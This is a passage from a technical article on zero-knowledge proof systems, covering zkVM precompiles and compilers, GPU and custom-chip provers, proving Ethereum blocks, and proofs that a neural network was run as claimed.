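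Thaler calls precompiles "a crutch". Developers must write the constraints by hand, and he expects such code to be full of bugs unless someone formally verifies it. Programs must also be changed to call a precompile. A bridge between two blockchains may use other hash functions and signature schemes, and each would need its own precompile. Moving data in and out adds work, and precompiles cannot use the program's memory, so he doubts that they help much with varied programs. He still expects them to remain important in the long run, once software can generate and verify them automatically.

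A hashing precompile speeds up only the hashing part of a program's proof. If it makes hashing 50 times faster to prove, total proving time falls by a factor of about 8.5 when hashing originally took 90% of that time, but only 1.1 when it took 10%. A benchmark made of hashing programs is therefore a poor guide to how the same zkVM performs on other programs.

In *Benchmarks Report*, a zkVM called Miden, which has a precompile for elliptic curves, proved a digital signature in 0.35 seconds with 36 MB of memory. This was faster than any other system the report names for this task. But Miden needed 35.6 seconds and 11.1 GB to prove the SHA-256 hash of a 2 KB message.

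Precompiles also distort speed comparisons based on cycles per second. A program that calls a precompile executes fewer RISC-V cycles, so a zkVM can finish sooner while proving fewer cycles per second. In one comparison with RISC Zero, Succinct had to give two different cycle counts for the same programs.

For Ethereum, Succinct has the better argument, since the workload is known in advance and consists largely of a few repeated operations. The company also makes its money from such workloads. Thaler's figure without precompiles is the relevant one for a program that nobody has prepared for.

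### What a better compiler can save

Since the prover has to prove every instruction, a compiler that produces fewer instructions makes proving faster. To measure this effect, Gassmann and colleagues compiled 58 programs for RISC Zero and SP1 with 71 settings: no optimisation, LLVM's six standard levels, and 64 optimisations applied one at a time. The programs included linear algebra, NASA's supercomputer benchmarks, hashing, signatures and the training of a tiny neural network.

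The standard compiler optimisation levels improved proving time by an average of 55.5% on RISC Zero and 51.1% on SP1. They sped up programs even more on an ordinary processor, so proving became faster but its overhead relative to running the program directly increased.

Compilers often optimise for features that a zkVM doesn't have. Division is slow on most processors, so LLVM replaces it with several shifts and additions. In one test, this made native execution 3.5 times faster but proving on RISC Zero 40% slower, because there were more instructions to prove. Removing branches has a similar effect. It prevents branch mispredictions on a processor, but a zkVM doesn't predict branches, so the change only adds instructions to prove.

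The team then changed fewer than 100 lines of LLVM to account for these differences. Running and recording became 4.6% faster on RISC Zero and 1% faster on SP1, on average, and 45% faster in the best case. An automated search for the best combination of optimisations for each program did better, improving proving time for the NASA programs by 17% on both zkVMs and making one of the programs more than twice as fast. For cryptographic programs, the gains were only 3.5% on RISC Zero and 6.8% on SP1, because precompiles already handle most of the computation.

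The search also found a setting that cut one program's cycle count by 59%, but only because of a bug in SP1. The program had silently stopped halfway, and SP1 still produced a proof that passed verification. The bug, which Succinct has fixed, illustrates why Thaler distrusts speed figures from unverified systems. In a later post, zkSecurity also reports finding soundness bugs in Jolt and OpenVM.

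### Keeping the prover's memory small

Unless the run is split, the prover's memory use grows with the run's length. Jolt's new version needs about 200 bytes per cycle. With 2 GB, it can prove 10 million cycles, which a 3 GHz processor executes in about 3 milliseconds. Proving one second of execution would take 600 GB. Jolt has not reached the Memory 1 stage, which requires zero knowledge and a limit of 2 GB for runs of any length. a16z crypto has not yet added zero knowledge to this version.

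Phones have even less memory. *Benchmarks Report* measured the older Jolt using about 3.3 GB on every task tested. The report's baseline Android phone has 3.8 GB in total, and a single app can use only part of that.

Splitting a program into pieces limits memory use to what one piece needs, and lets several machines work on different pieces at the same time. Smaller pieces need less memory but more merging. In one test by Gassmann and colleagues, a change to the compiler made SP1 split a program into 20 pieces instead of 16, and proving took 27% longer.

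a16z crypto's *Streaming*, a page of Jolt's documentation, explains how the streaming prover planned for Jolt would avoid recursion. In the earlier sum-check example, the prover's first message depended only on two sums, 13 and 8. A prover can add these up while the program runs and discard each value immediately. For the next round, it needs the values again, so it runs the program a second time.

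Each round halves the list, so after a few rounds the prover can store what remains. For example, a list of 2^32 field elements of 16 bytes each takes up 69 GB, but only 1 GB is left after six rounds.

Running the program again adds little work, since proving takes thousands of times more computation than native execution. The larger risk is repeating field arithmetic on each pass. a16z crypto expects to avoid most of this with algorithms that handle several rounds per pass, and predicts a slowdown of well under a factor of two. In August 2025, it named the streaming prover as its next major target. Thirteen months later, Jolt's memory use still grew with every cycle.

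## Faster hardware and the proving of Ethereum blocks

Most zkVM developers measure their provers on graphics cards (GPUs), because a prover repeats a few operations on millions of separate numbers, and a GPU can run thousands of these operations at once. The speedup depends on how much arithmetic the prover does with each byte it fetches from memory.

### What a GPU speeds up

Provers that commit with elliptic curves traditionally spend about 70% of their time adding up curve points and most of the rest on Fourier transforms. In *ZKProphet*, Verma, Yuan and colleagues (2025) timed the fastest public GPU programs for both tasks on an Nvidia A40 and compared them with a standard software library on a server with two 64-core AMD processors. The table shows the CPUs' time and energy use as multiples of the GPU's.

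| Numbers processed | Curve sums: time | Curve sums: energy | Transforms: time | Transforms: energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^16 | 53 | 2.7 | 12 | 2.7 |
| 2^20 | 176 | 28 | 35 | 3.2 |
| 2^22 | 408 | 103 | 51 | 3.3 |
| 2^26 | 800 | 398 | 24 | 3.6 |

A single field multiplication is slower on the GPU, taking about 2,660 cycles compared with 402 on the CPU. The GPU makes up for this by running up to 10,752 threads in parallel, while a typical CPU supports about 256.

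Curve sums suit a GPU well because adding two points takes about ten field multiplications, and the best programs load the next points while computing. But a transform does only one multiplication per pair of numbers before the next stage rearranges them. Existing transform programs also spent far longer copying data between the CPU and the GPU than computing.

Transforms soon take most of the proving time because they speed up less than curve sums. If curve sums take 70% of the time and become 800 times faster, while transforms take the other 30% and become 24 times faster, the whole prover becomes only about 76 times faster. Transforms then take 93% of the remaining time. Verma and colleagues measured a transform share of up to 91%, and found that complete GPU provers were at best about 200 times faster than the CPU.

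Newer GPUs speed up proving less than their reputation suggests. Field arithmetic runs entirely on a GPU's 32-bit integer units, and a multiplication took about the same number of cycles on all eight models the team tested. Newer cards prove faster mainly because they have more of these units. The L40S, for example, was 1.5 times as fast as the H100. Nvidia has put many of its recent improvements into tensor cores, which do the matrix arithmetic of neural networks, and the provers don't use them.

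In the sum-check protocol, what takes the most time on a GPU depends on the size of the numbers. Narang, Daftardar and Reagen (2026), in *zkDuel*, ran the protocol on H100 and A100 GPUs with 25 kinds of constraint and numbers of 32 to 256 bits. With 256-bit numbers, arithmetic took most of the time, because a GPU has to assemble each product from 64 multiplications of 32-bit pieces and then reduce the result modulo the prime. With 32-bit numbers, the arithmetic is so quick that the fixed time needed to start each round on the GPU can matter more.

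An FPGA is a chip whose circuits developers can reconfigure. Its multipliers can be any width, so it suits unusual fields and single-bit operations, but it runs at a lower clock speed than a GPU. A dedicated chip has multipliers of the right width and runs at full speed, but its designers must choose the proof system before manufacturing it.

### Chips designed for proving

Daftardar, Bünz and colleagues (2025), in *Need for zkSpeed*, designed a chip for HyperPlonk, a proof system that combines elliptic-curve commitments with sum-check. Nobody has manufactured the chip. The team generated the main circuits for an older 22-nanometre process, scaled their size, speed and power to 7 nanometres, and simulated the rest. In simulation, the chip is on average 801 times faster than a 32-core AMD processor. For a circuit of about a million gates, it cuts proving time from 8.6 seconds to 11.4 milliseconds.

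The team also counted the arithmetic and the memory traffic of the software prover for a circuit of that size. This table adds up their figures by type of work:

| Work | Field multiplications | Data moved | Multiplications per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve sums | 4,820 million | 548 MB | about 8 |
| Sum-check rounds | 204 million | 1,798 MB | about 0.1 |
| Folding the tables between rounds | 34 million | 2,700 MB | about 0.01 |

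More multipliers speed up the curve sums, but they do little to speed up sum-check once memory cannot deliver data fast enough. The chip can move 2 terabytes per second, so the data for the folding step takes about 1.4 milliseconds to transfer. The 44 multipliers reserved for this step could finish the arithmetic in under 0.8 milliseconds.

This result differs from that of Narang and colleagues, who found sum-check limited mainly by arithmetic, because the hardware is different. Each multiplier on this chip can start a full 255-bit product every clock cycle, so the arithmetic finishes early and memory becomes the bottleneck.

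Daftardar and colleagues compared their design with two earlier ones, also simulated, on circuits 16 times as large:

| Design | Proof system | Proving time | Chip area | Power | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SZKP+ | Groth16 | 28 ms | 353 mm² | over 220 W | 0.18 KB |
| NoCap | Spartan with Orion | 151 ms | 39 mm² | 62 W | 8.1 MB |
| zkSpeed | HyperPlonk | 172 ms | 366 mm² | 171 W | 5.1 KB |

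NoCap needs about a ninth of zkSpeed's area for a similar proving time, largely because it works with 64-bit numbers. One of its multipliers takes up 0.002 mm², compared with 0.133 mm² for a 255-bit one. But its proofs are about 1,600 times larger. SZKP+ is the fastest and has the smallest proofs, but it uses Groth16, which requires a new trusted setup for every program.

*zkPHIRE* (2025), a successor to zkSpeed, reports average speedups of 1,486 times over a CPU and 11.87 times over earlier chip designs on the same applications. Part of the gain probably comes from its support for more complex gates, which may reduce the number of gates an application needs.

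Mo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Proofs Meet Hardware*, simulated optimized chip designs for Fourier transforms and sum-check, with equal on-chip memory and bandwidth, and found that neither was better in every case. Hardware designers have long assumed that transforms suit chips better, although sum-check needs less arithmetic. Transforms have an advantage when a constraint adds many polynomials together, because a transform needs only one polynomial on the chip at a time and reuses each number through every stage, while sum-check needs all the polynomials at once. But if the constraint multiplies three polynomials instead of two, the transform doubles in size, while sum-check only has to evaluate each line at one more point.

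On-chip memory avoids the traffic but takes up space that could hold multipliers. For a constraint that multiplies two polynomials of 2^17 values, Mo and colleagues needed 18 MB to keep everything on the chip, which by their figures takes as much area as 120 multipliers. The data for the largest workloads did not fit, and memory bandwidth limited both methods.

### Less waiting, less energy or less work

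Faster hardware may not cut energy use as much as it cuts proving time, and it may not reduce the amount of computation at all. In Verma and colleagues' measurements, the GPU was 800 times faster on the largest curve sums and used about 400 times less energy. On transforms of 2^22 numbers, it was 51 times faster but used only 3.3 times less energy.

Those last two figures are hard to reconcile. They imply that the GPU drew 15 times as much power as the CPUs. Nvidia rates the A40 at 300 watts, so the CPUs would have drawn about 20 watts, far less than two busy 64-core processors need. Either the CPU program left most of the cores idle, in which case the speedup partly reflects a weak baseline, or the energy measurement covered more than the part the team timed.

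zkSpeed should save nearly as much energy as time, because its power density is no higher than the CPU's. But it leaves the amount of work almost unchanged. The main steps of the HyperPlonk prover take 5.1 billion field multiplications for a circuit of about a million gates, or roughly 4,900 per gate. Running the circuit natively takes about one field operation per gate. If the native program could use the chip's multipliers as efficiently as the prover does, the overhead would still be in the thousands.

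Reducing the work itself takes a better algorithm, such as an optimization that Narang and colleagues tested. In each round of sum-check, the prover draws a line through two values and evaluates it at several whole numbers. If the line is 5 at 0 and 8 at 1, the next values are 11, 14 and 17, which the prover can get by adding 3 each time. For constraints of degree 7, this replaces eight wide multiplications with 21 additions for every pair of values. The optimization made the evaluation step 1.55 to 1.75 times faster on 256-bit numbers, and it would help on any hardware.

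Whether the native baseline should also run on faster hardware depends on the program. An Ethereum node already runs on hardware that suits it. Hagopian (2025), in *Benchmarking zkVMs for Ethereum*, lists the advantages of an ordinary processor, such as vector instructions, fast caches and predicting which instructions come next. The emulated processor inside a zkVM has none of these. Because transactions often depend on one another, a GPU would barely speed up a node, so it is fair to compare a GPU prover with a CPU baseline in money or energy. For a program that multiplies large matrices, the native baseline should also run on a GPU, where it can use the tensor cores that the prover leaves idle.

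### Proving a block within twelve seconds

Ethereum adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds, and every full node executes all of them again to check the result. Each basic operation, or *opcode*, uses a fixed amount of *gas*, which is meant to reflect how much computation the operation needs. A limit on the gas per block lets ordinary machines keep up.

To prove a block, a zkVM runs the same kind of client program that a node runs, compiled for the zkVM's processor. Hagopian estimates that the two versions share about 90% of their code. The main difference is that the zkVM version has no database, so it receives the account data it needs as input and must check that data against the Merkle root of the previous block. This adds hashing, which is slow to prove.

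Gold explains that the Ethereum Foundation based its targets on the network's timing and on what people can run at home. Blocks are 12 seconds apart, and sending data around the network takes about 1.5 seconds, which leaves roughly 10 seconds for the proof. The hardware limit of $100,000 is close to the roughly $80,000 in coins that each validator (a participant who votes on blocks) had to deposit at the time. The power limit of 10 kilowatts is about what a house can supply. The Foundation wants some validators to be able to prove from home, so that the network does not depend on a few data centres to include every transaction. It also asks for 128-bit security and open-source code.

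Ethereum's current rules leave much less than 10 seconds for proving. Validators have to download a block, execute it and vote on it within the first four seconds of the interval. According to *L1-zkEVM Roadmap 2026*, a post on the Ethereum Magicians forum, only one or two of those seconds would be available for proving. A planned change to how validators vote would extend the proving time to between six and nine seconds, but a proof that took the full 10-second target would still be too late.

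### From 160 graphics cards to eight

In December 2025, Kadianakis reported that proving time had fallen from 16 minutes to 16 seconds and cost by a factor of 45. He also wrote that zkVMs could now prove 99% of blocks in under 10 seconds on the target hardware. Adding more GPUs alone would have cut proving time but not cost, so most of the 60-fold speedup must have come from better software or cheaper hardware.

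The research firm Four Pillars compared two of the 2025 systems, Succinct's SP1 Hypercube and Brevis's Pico Prism. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sepolia Trial Produces Block Proofs in 6 to 7 Seconds*, published in October 2026, reports the latest test, on a test network whose coins have no value.

| System | GPUs | Price of the cards | Blocks | Proving time | Estimated cost per block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
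| SP1 Hypercube, May 2025 | 160 RTX 4090 | $256,000 | up to 36 million gas | 92.8% within 12 s | 6.5 cents |
| Pico Prism, Oct. 2025 | 64 | $128,000 | up to 36 million gas | average 6.0 s, 98.9% within 10 s | 2.5 cents |
| Pico Prism, Oct. 2025 | 64 | $128,000 | up to 45 million gas | average 6.9 s, 96.8% within 10 s | 2.7 cents |
| OpenVM, Oct. 2026 | 8 RTX 5090 per client | about $16,000 | Sepolia | 6–7 s | 0.3 cents |

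The last column is a rough estimate that spreads the price of the cards over three years of blocks and adds electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Nvidia rates the RTX 4090 at 450 watts and the RTX 5090 at 575, and the estimate assumes that Pico Prism used the RTX 5090. For SP1, it uses the 10.8 seconds that Succinct reported for one block. The estimate excludes servers, staff and power used between proofs. Four Pillars' hardware prices also seem to exclude servers, since they come to $1,600 and $2,000 per card, the list prices of the two models. The OpenVM row also uses $2,000 per card.

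At their rated power, SP1's 160 GPUs would draw 72 kilowatts, more than seven times the Foundation's limit. Pico Prism's 64 GPUs would draw about 37 kilowatts. Brevis said it wanted to prove 99% of blocks in time with fewer than 16 GPUs, at a cost of about $40,000.

The Sepolia test used 16 cards, which would draw 9.2 kilowatts. Tau Lepton, a research engineer at the Ethereum Foundation, gave eight cards to each of two client programs, reth and ethrex. By late October, the test had produced more than 36,000 proofs, or two and a half days of operation if both clients proved every block.

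Using two clients protects against a bug in one of them, but both ran on OpenVM, so a bug in OpenVM could affect every proof. Gold plans for validators to check several proofs from different zkVMs, perhaps three. Lepton intends to vary which provers and clients it combines in later runs. It says that validators should keep executing blocks themselves and should not yet rely on the proofs when they vote.

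Proving blocks in six to seven seconds on Sepolia also doesn't show that eight cards are enough for Ethereum's main network. EconoTimes doesn't report the gas in the test blocks, the share of proofs that came late, or the security level. The estimate of 0.3 cents is therefore the least certain in the table.

The overhead of such a proof again depends on whether it is measured in time or energy. *A native zkEVM scales bandwidth, not just execution* (neuder, 2026) reports that blocks on the main network often take less than 100 milliseconds to execute. If Sepolia's blocks take about 100 milliseconds too, the proof takes about 65 times as long as native execution. The energy overhead is much higher, at about 3,000 times, because eight cards running for 6.5 seconds use about 30,000 joules, while a processor drawing 100 watts would use 10 joules in 100 milliseconds.

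### Blocks that are slow to prove

Ethereum charges gas for each opcode based on how long it takes to run on an ordinary processor, so two blocks that use the same amount of gas can take very different times to prove. Someone could deliberately fill a block with the opcodes that take longest to prove, which might stall the network if it depended on proofs.

Blocks can also be unusually slow to prove without any attack. *The Hunt*, a post on Ethereum's research forum, searched the proving times that zkVM teams had submitted to the website Ethproofs. For each team and day, it estimated how proving time normally rises with gas, then picked out the blocks that took much longer than expected. It found 228 and compared each with a block that used about as much gas and that the same team had proved around the same time. The slow blocks typically took two to four times as long, so a prover that normally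 needs 6.5 seconds would take 13 to 26.

The slow blocks used more of their gas on elliptic-curve operations and on multiplication and addition modulo a chosen number. They used about 5.6 times as much gas as the comparison blocks on point evaluation, which checks a commitment. The post treats this ratio as a first sign of how far point evaluation is underpriced. But the ratio only shows where the gas went, and the time needed to prove each operation has to be measured directly.

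In *Measuring Per-Opcode Proving Time*, Oshitani measured how long SP1 and RISC Zero take to prove individual opcodes on four RTX 4090s. For each opcode, the tests used several blocks that differed only in how often the opcode appeared. The slope of proving time against gas is the opcode's own proving time per unit of gas, excluding the fixed time it takes to prove a block.

SP1's proving time rose by 3.78 microseconds for each unit of gas spent on ordinary addition. At that rate, a block with 36 million gas spent entirely on additions would take 136 seconds to prove on the four cards. Meeting the 10-second target would take about 54 cards, even if the work divided perfectly among them. Cryptographic operations, division and remainders took longer to prove per unit of gas. Writing log entries took the least time per unit, because most of its gas is charged for data instead of computation.

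The two zkVMs are also slow at different operations. Keccak, the hash function that Ethereum uses most, took about 12 times as long per unit of gas on RISC Zero as on SP1, while SHA-256 was about 10 times faster on RISC Zero. Oshitani suspects that each zkVM has precompiles that the other lacks.

Counting zkVM cycles would not solve the pricing problem, because some operations take longer to prove per cycle than others. In SP1, an elliptic-curve addition took about 930 nanoseconds per cycle, while removing a value from the stack took 63. Oshitani suggests a second kind of gas based on measured proving time, with its own limit per block. Developers could also make the slow operations faster to prove, or Ethereum could charge more gas for them.

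New prices would have to suit several zkVMs with different weaknesses. *The Hunt* asks whether they should follow the fastest zkVM, the slowest or something in between. If every block needs proofs from three zkVMs, the third to finish determines whether the network keeps up, so prices based on the fastest would be too low.

Hagopian and his colleagues at the Ethereum Foundation are testing these extreme cases systematically. They create blocks that spend all their gas on a single opcode, then prove them with different combinations of client and zkVM. Hagopian thinks good results on average blocks are not enough, because an attacker would choose the worst block.

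### Why a blockchain can afford proofs

A proof of an Ethereum block replaces the same computation on many machines. Suppose N nodes would each execute a block at cost c. With a proof, one prover spends k·c, where k is the prover overhead, and each node spends v on checking. The total falls if

k·c + N·v < N·c, or k < N(1 − v/c).

If checking costs next to nothing, the overhead only has to be smaller than the number of nodes.

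By Thaler's 2025 figures, proving Ethereum blocks costs under $1 million a year, and executing them costs each node about $25 a year. The ratio of the two, k, is therefore up to 40,000. At that ratio, a proof reduces the total cost only if it replaces execution on more than 40,000 nodes. Ten thousand nodes would spend about $250,000 a year on executing blocks.

Ethereum produces about 2.6 million blocks a year. At the Sepolia estimate of 0.3 cents per block, proving them all would cost under $9,000, or about 350 times Thaler's figure for one node. Servers and spare provers might double the cost, but if checking the proofs were free, several hundred nodes would still be enough to justify it.

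But neuder estimates that checking a proof takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, while executing a block often takes less than 100. If nodes check three proofs, v is larger than c, and the right-hand side of the formula is negative. At today's block sizes, no prover, however efficient, would then reduce the total work.

Larger blocks change this, because execution time grows in proportion to the gas while checking time grows only slowly. The next table assumes that a node needs 100 milliseconds to execute a block of today's size and to check each of three proofs, and, for simplicity, that checking time stays constant. It includes the prover's work three times, once for each proof.

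| Block size | Executing the block | Checking three proofs | Nodes needed if k = 350 per proof | Nodes needed if k = 40,000 per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | no number is enough | no number is enough |
| 10 times larger | 1 s | 0.3 s | 1,500 | 171,000 |
| 100 times larger | 10 s | 0.3 s | 1,080 | 124,000 |

Nodes also have to download the proofs. Three 300 KiB proofs take about 0.8 seconds on the 10-megabit connection that Ethereum requires, several times as long as downloading a block today. A block ten times larger would take more than a second. neuder therefore considers it just as important that nodes stop downloading whole blocks. Under the proposal EIP-8142, they would download small random samples to confirm that the data are available, and rely on the proofs for correctness.

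N should include only the nodes that would stop executing blocks. A commenter on neuder's post objects that people who use Ethereum need nodes with the current account data, which a proof does not provide. Another replies that such a node could apply a proven list of changes to its data without executing the transactions. N stays large if that works and otherwise shrinks to the validators that only vote. N is also smaller than the number of validators, because one machine can run many.

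With proofs, Ethereum could process many more transactions without requiring every participant to buy a faster machine. Every node now has to keep up by executing each block itself, but a few fast provers could do the proving while the other nodes only check the proofs. This benefit is more important than saving $25 a year per node, which would hardly justify the effort, especially since node operators already own their computers.

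The users who pay for proving would barely notice the cost. Even $1 million a year is only 38 cents per block, or about 0.02 cents for each of the roughly 1,700 simple transfers that fit in a block with 36 million gas. Kadianakis estimates that the network protects hundreds of billions of dollars.

Most other computations have far fewer interested parties. When one client checks one result, N is 1, so the formula requires an overhead below 1, which a prover cannot achieve if it has to run the program itself.

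## Proving that a neural network was run or trained as claimed

A client who pays for answers from a large neural network can rarely tell whether the provider ran that network or a smaller, cheaper one. A *proof of inference* shows that a given network, fixed by a commitment to its weights (the numbers set by training), produced a given output from a given input. The provider can keep the weights secret, in which case the client could not rerun the network even with enough computing power.

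Proving that a neural network was run correctly takes far longer than running it. In *zkComposer*, Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026) tested zkGPT, a 2025 proof system for language models, on a machine with 192 processor cores. They used GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that is tiny by current standards. Computing a response of 64 *tokens* (words or pieces of words) took 94.55 milliseconds, while proving it took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long.

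Nearly all the arithmetic in such a network is matrix multiplication, which provers can handle with almost no extra computation, so the overhead must come from elsewhere.

### One layer, step by step

A *transformer*, the kind of network behind today's language models, is a stack of similar layers. Each layer works on a list of numbers for every token. Its attention part scores how relevant each token is to every other and mixes their lists accordingly. The other part multiplies each list by a large matrix, applies an *activation function* to every number and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The simplest activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero.

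To prove a layer, the provider first commits to its weights. One commitment can serve for every later proof with the same model.

The next problem is rounding. Networks normally compute with floating-point numbers, which a finite field doesn't have. Chen, Tang and Kang (2025), in *ZKTorch*, describe the usual remedy, which is to store every number as an integer with a fixed scale. Suppose the scale is 1/16. An input of 0.73 then becomes 12, and a weight of −0.41 becomes −7. Their product is −84, but in units of 1/256, so the prover has to divide by 16 and round before the next step. It claims that the result is −5 and proves this with the equation

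−84 + 8 = 16·(−5) + 4.

Adding 8 makes the division round to the nearest integer. The prover uses a lookup to show that the remainder, 4, lies between 0 and 15. It must also show that the quotient, −5, lies in the permitted range, because every number in a prime field can be divided by 16, and a false remainder would give some other, enormous quotient.

Proving the matrix products requires only Thaler's protocol, which reduces a claim about a product to one claim about its input and one about the weights.

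The attention scores then go through *softmax*, which turns them into positive shares that add up to 1:

softmax(zᵢ) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

A field has no exponential function, so the prover looks the values up in a table. For the scores 2, 1 and 0, subtracting the largest from each gives 0, −1 and −2 and leaves the shares unchanged. In units of 1/256, the table returns 256, 94 and 35, which add up to 385. The shares are 170, 63 and 23 in the same units, and the prover proves each division like the rounding above. For the middle share, it shows that 94·256 + 192 = 63·385 + 1, where 192 is half of 385, rounded down, and that the remainder, 1, is below 385.

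Real scores have too many possible values for one table. Because exp(a + b) = exp(a)·exp(b), the prover can split a 16-bit score into two bytes, look up each in a table of 256 rows and multiply the results.

Finally, the prover has to link the layers. In zkGPT, the prover works backwards through the layers, as in CMT, and ends with claims about the input and the committed weights. Each challenge is a hash of everything the prover has sent so far, so the prover must finish one layer's proof before starting the next.

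Sanjaya and colleagues' own system, zkComposer, cuts this chain into pieces. The prover commits to the numbers that pass from one piece to the next and uses the same commitment in both pieces' proofs, so the proofs must agree on those numbers. A random mask hides the numbers from the verifier. The prover can then work on the pieces in parallel, and for GPT-2 the extra commitments take 1–3% of the proving time. *NanoZK* (2026) proves every layer separately and links the proofs with a chain of SHA-256 hashes. Checking all the proofs for a 12-layer model takes about 22 milliseconds.

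### Where the time goes

The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers, 12 sets of attention scores per layer and lists of 768 numbers. These dimensions determine how many operations of each type one layer performs for 64 tokens:

| Operation | Number per layer |
|---|---|
| Multiplications in matrix products | 459 million |
| Roundings after matrix products | 541,000 |
| Activation functions | 197,000 |
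| Rescaling of the lists (normalisation) | 98,000 |
| Exponentials for softmax | 49,000 |

The network has only about one non-linear step for every 500 multiplications, but proving the matrix products adds little more than one field multiplication per weight, or about 7 million in all. Each of the 885,000 non-linear steps needs at least one lookup and often several, and the prover may have to commit to the looked-up values as well as the remainders. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that non-linear functions and number formats often dominate the prover's work.

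The number of committed values grows quickly because the lookup method described earlier needs a reciprocal for every lookup. An earlier version of *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a system for commercial language-model services, committed to 2.36 billion such reciprocals, and the data for opening its commitments took up 149.8 MB of the proof. The newer version replaces both the reciprocals and the openings.

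The prover can avoid computing the reciprocals by adding the fractions in pairs, using a/b + c/d = (ad + bc)/bd, until a single fraction is left. The sum-check protocol can prove each round of additions. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses this method in a prover for much larger models.

*Bionetta* (2025), a technical report from the companies Rarimo and Distributed Lab, describes a zkML framework that writes a network's weights into the constraints as fixed numbers. Weighted sums then add no constraints, just as XOR adds none in Flock. By the report's count, a layer with 2,000 inputs and 100 ReLU outputs needs about 3,700 constraints, compared with roughly 200,000 in a common alternative format. All 3,700 come from the ReLUs and their lookup table. The proofs are only 320 bytes long. But the method works only if the weights are public, and every new set of weights needs a new trusted setup.

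The overhead also looks high because running the network without a proof is so fast. A GPU's tensor cores do most of that computation, often with numbers of 8 bits or fewer, but most of the work of proving can't be done on tensor cores.

Sanjaya and colleagues used a processor for both, and their baseline was not especially fast. GPT-2's 12 layers need about 5.5 billion multiplications for 64 tokens. The baseline took 94.55 milliseconds on 192 cores, or about 0.3 billion multiplications per core per second, while a core with vector instructions can reach tens of billions. Keeping 192 cores busy with such a small job is hard, but a better program would probably be faster, which would raise the overhead above 1,560.

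zkGPT made poor use of the cores too. It took 160.5 seconds with 16 threads and 147.7 with 192, because the additional threads mostly waited for data from memory.

### Why it pays to prove many tokens at once

Let X be a matrix with one row for each of m tokens, and W an n × n weight matrix. Computing XW takes m·n² multiplications. To prove the product, the prover condenses X into one list, which takes about m·n multiplications, and W into another, which takes about n². The sum-check on these two lists takes only a small multiple of n. Compared with the native work, the extra work is therefore about

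(n² + m·n) ÷ (m·n²) = 1/m + 1/n.

The next table uses n = 4,096. The last column assumes, for illustration, that one field multiplication takes as long as 1,000 low-precision multiplications on tensor cores.

| Tokens proved together | Native multiplications | Extra field multiplications | Ratio | Ratio in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.8 million | 16.8 million | 1 | 1,000 |
| 64 | 1.07 billion | 17.0 million | 0.016 | 16 |
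| 4,096 | 68.7 billion | 33.6 million | 0.0005 | 0.5 |

With 4,096 tokens, native execution uses every weight 4,096 times, while the prover condenses W only once. This difference makes matrix products efficient to prove. It disappears for a single token, because native execution then uses each weight only once, as the proof does.

A language model generates its reply one token at a time, but the prover can wait until the reply is complete and then prove all the tokens together, since by then it has the input to every step. It could also combine tokens from different clients, because all the tokens go through the same weights.

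The saving applies only to the weight matrices. With 12 pieces, zkComposer took 30.6 seconds to prove 64 tokens, 57.0 for 128 and 100.4 for 256. Time per token fell only 18%, from 0.48 to 0.39 seconds. If condensing and committing to the weights had taken half of the time for 64 tokens, spreading that work over 256 tokens would have cut the time per token by more than a third. So most of this prover's work must repeat for every token, as the non-linear steps do.

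Very long sequences bring back some of the overhead, because attention computes a score for every pair of tokens. Going from 64 tokens to 4,096 multiplies the number of scores by 4,096, from 49,000 to 201 million in a layer with 12 sets of scores. A prover can skip the half that score a token against later ones. Allen and colleagues name long contexts as one of the main remaining difficulties.

### Measured results

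Sanjaya and colleagues measured all the results in the rows for GPT-2 and VGG16, an image-recognition network, on the same 192-core machine. The two rows for Sable are Solberg's own results. Qwen3 is a family of models from Alibaba with public weights.

| System | Model | Tokens | Hardware | Proving time | Native time | Proof size | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 64 | 192 cores | 147.7 s | 0.095 s | 109 KB | 241 GB |
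| zkComposer, 12 pieces in parallel | GPT-2 | 64 | 192 cores | 30.6 s | 0.095 s | 269 KB | 211 GB |
| zkComposer, 12 pieces in sequence | GPT-2 | 64 | 192 cores | 288.5 s | 0.095 s | not stated | 32 GB |
| zkComposer, 48 pieces | GPT-2 | 256 | 192 cores | 88.5 s | not stated | 2.1 MB | not stated |
| zkCNN | VGG16 | none | 192 cores | 67.0 s | not stated | 345 KB | 9.6 GB |
| zkComposer, 5 pieces | VGG16 | none | 192 cores | 20.6 s | not stated | 1.0 MB | 17 GB |
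| Sable | Qwen3-32B | 4,096 | one GPU | 121.8 s | about 2.4–3.0 s (implied) | 106–477 MiB | not stated |
| Sable | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 | one GPU | 84.7 s | not stated | 106–477 MiB | not stated |

zkComposer reduces the overhead for GPT-2 from 1,560 to about 320 when it proves 12 pieces in parallel. This mainly saves waiting time, since the prover does slightly more total work than zkGPT. Proving the pieces one after another takes nearly twice as long as zkGPT but needs less than a seventh of the memory, which fits on a single data-centre GPU.

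Solberg reports that a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens with the project's own inference software. Sable's proving time per parameter and token is about 20,000 times lower than zkGPT's. Much of that gap comes from using a GPU instead of a CPU, and some from the longer sequence. Sable also uses a small field and doesn't hide the weights.

The native time in the table assumes that the ratio of 41 to 50 holds for Qwen3-32B. Native execution would then handle at least 1,300 tokens a second. A GPU that generates tokens one at a time has to read all the model's weights for each token. At one byte per weight, 1,300 tokens a second would require reading over 40 terabytes a second, more than any single GPU can deliver. The baseline therefore almost certainly processes the tokens in parallel, as a server does when it reads a prompt. This baseline is the right one for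 comparing the amount of work, but for someone who watches a long reply appear token by token, the proof would multiply the total wait by much less than 41.

Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, but the proofs are hundreds or thousands of times larger than zkGPT's. Checking one takes 19 to 56 seconds on a single processor core, while anyone with the public weights and a suitable GPU could recompute the answer in about 3 seconds. Solberg describes the system as suited to open-weight models and to verifiers, such as auditors, who can handle proofs of this size.

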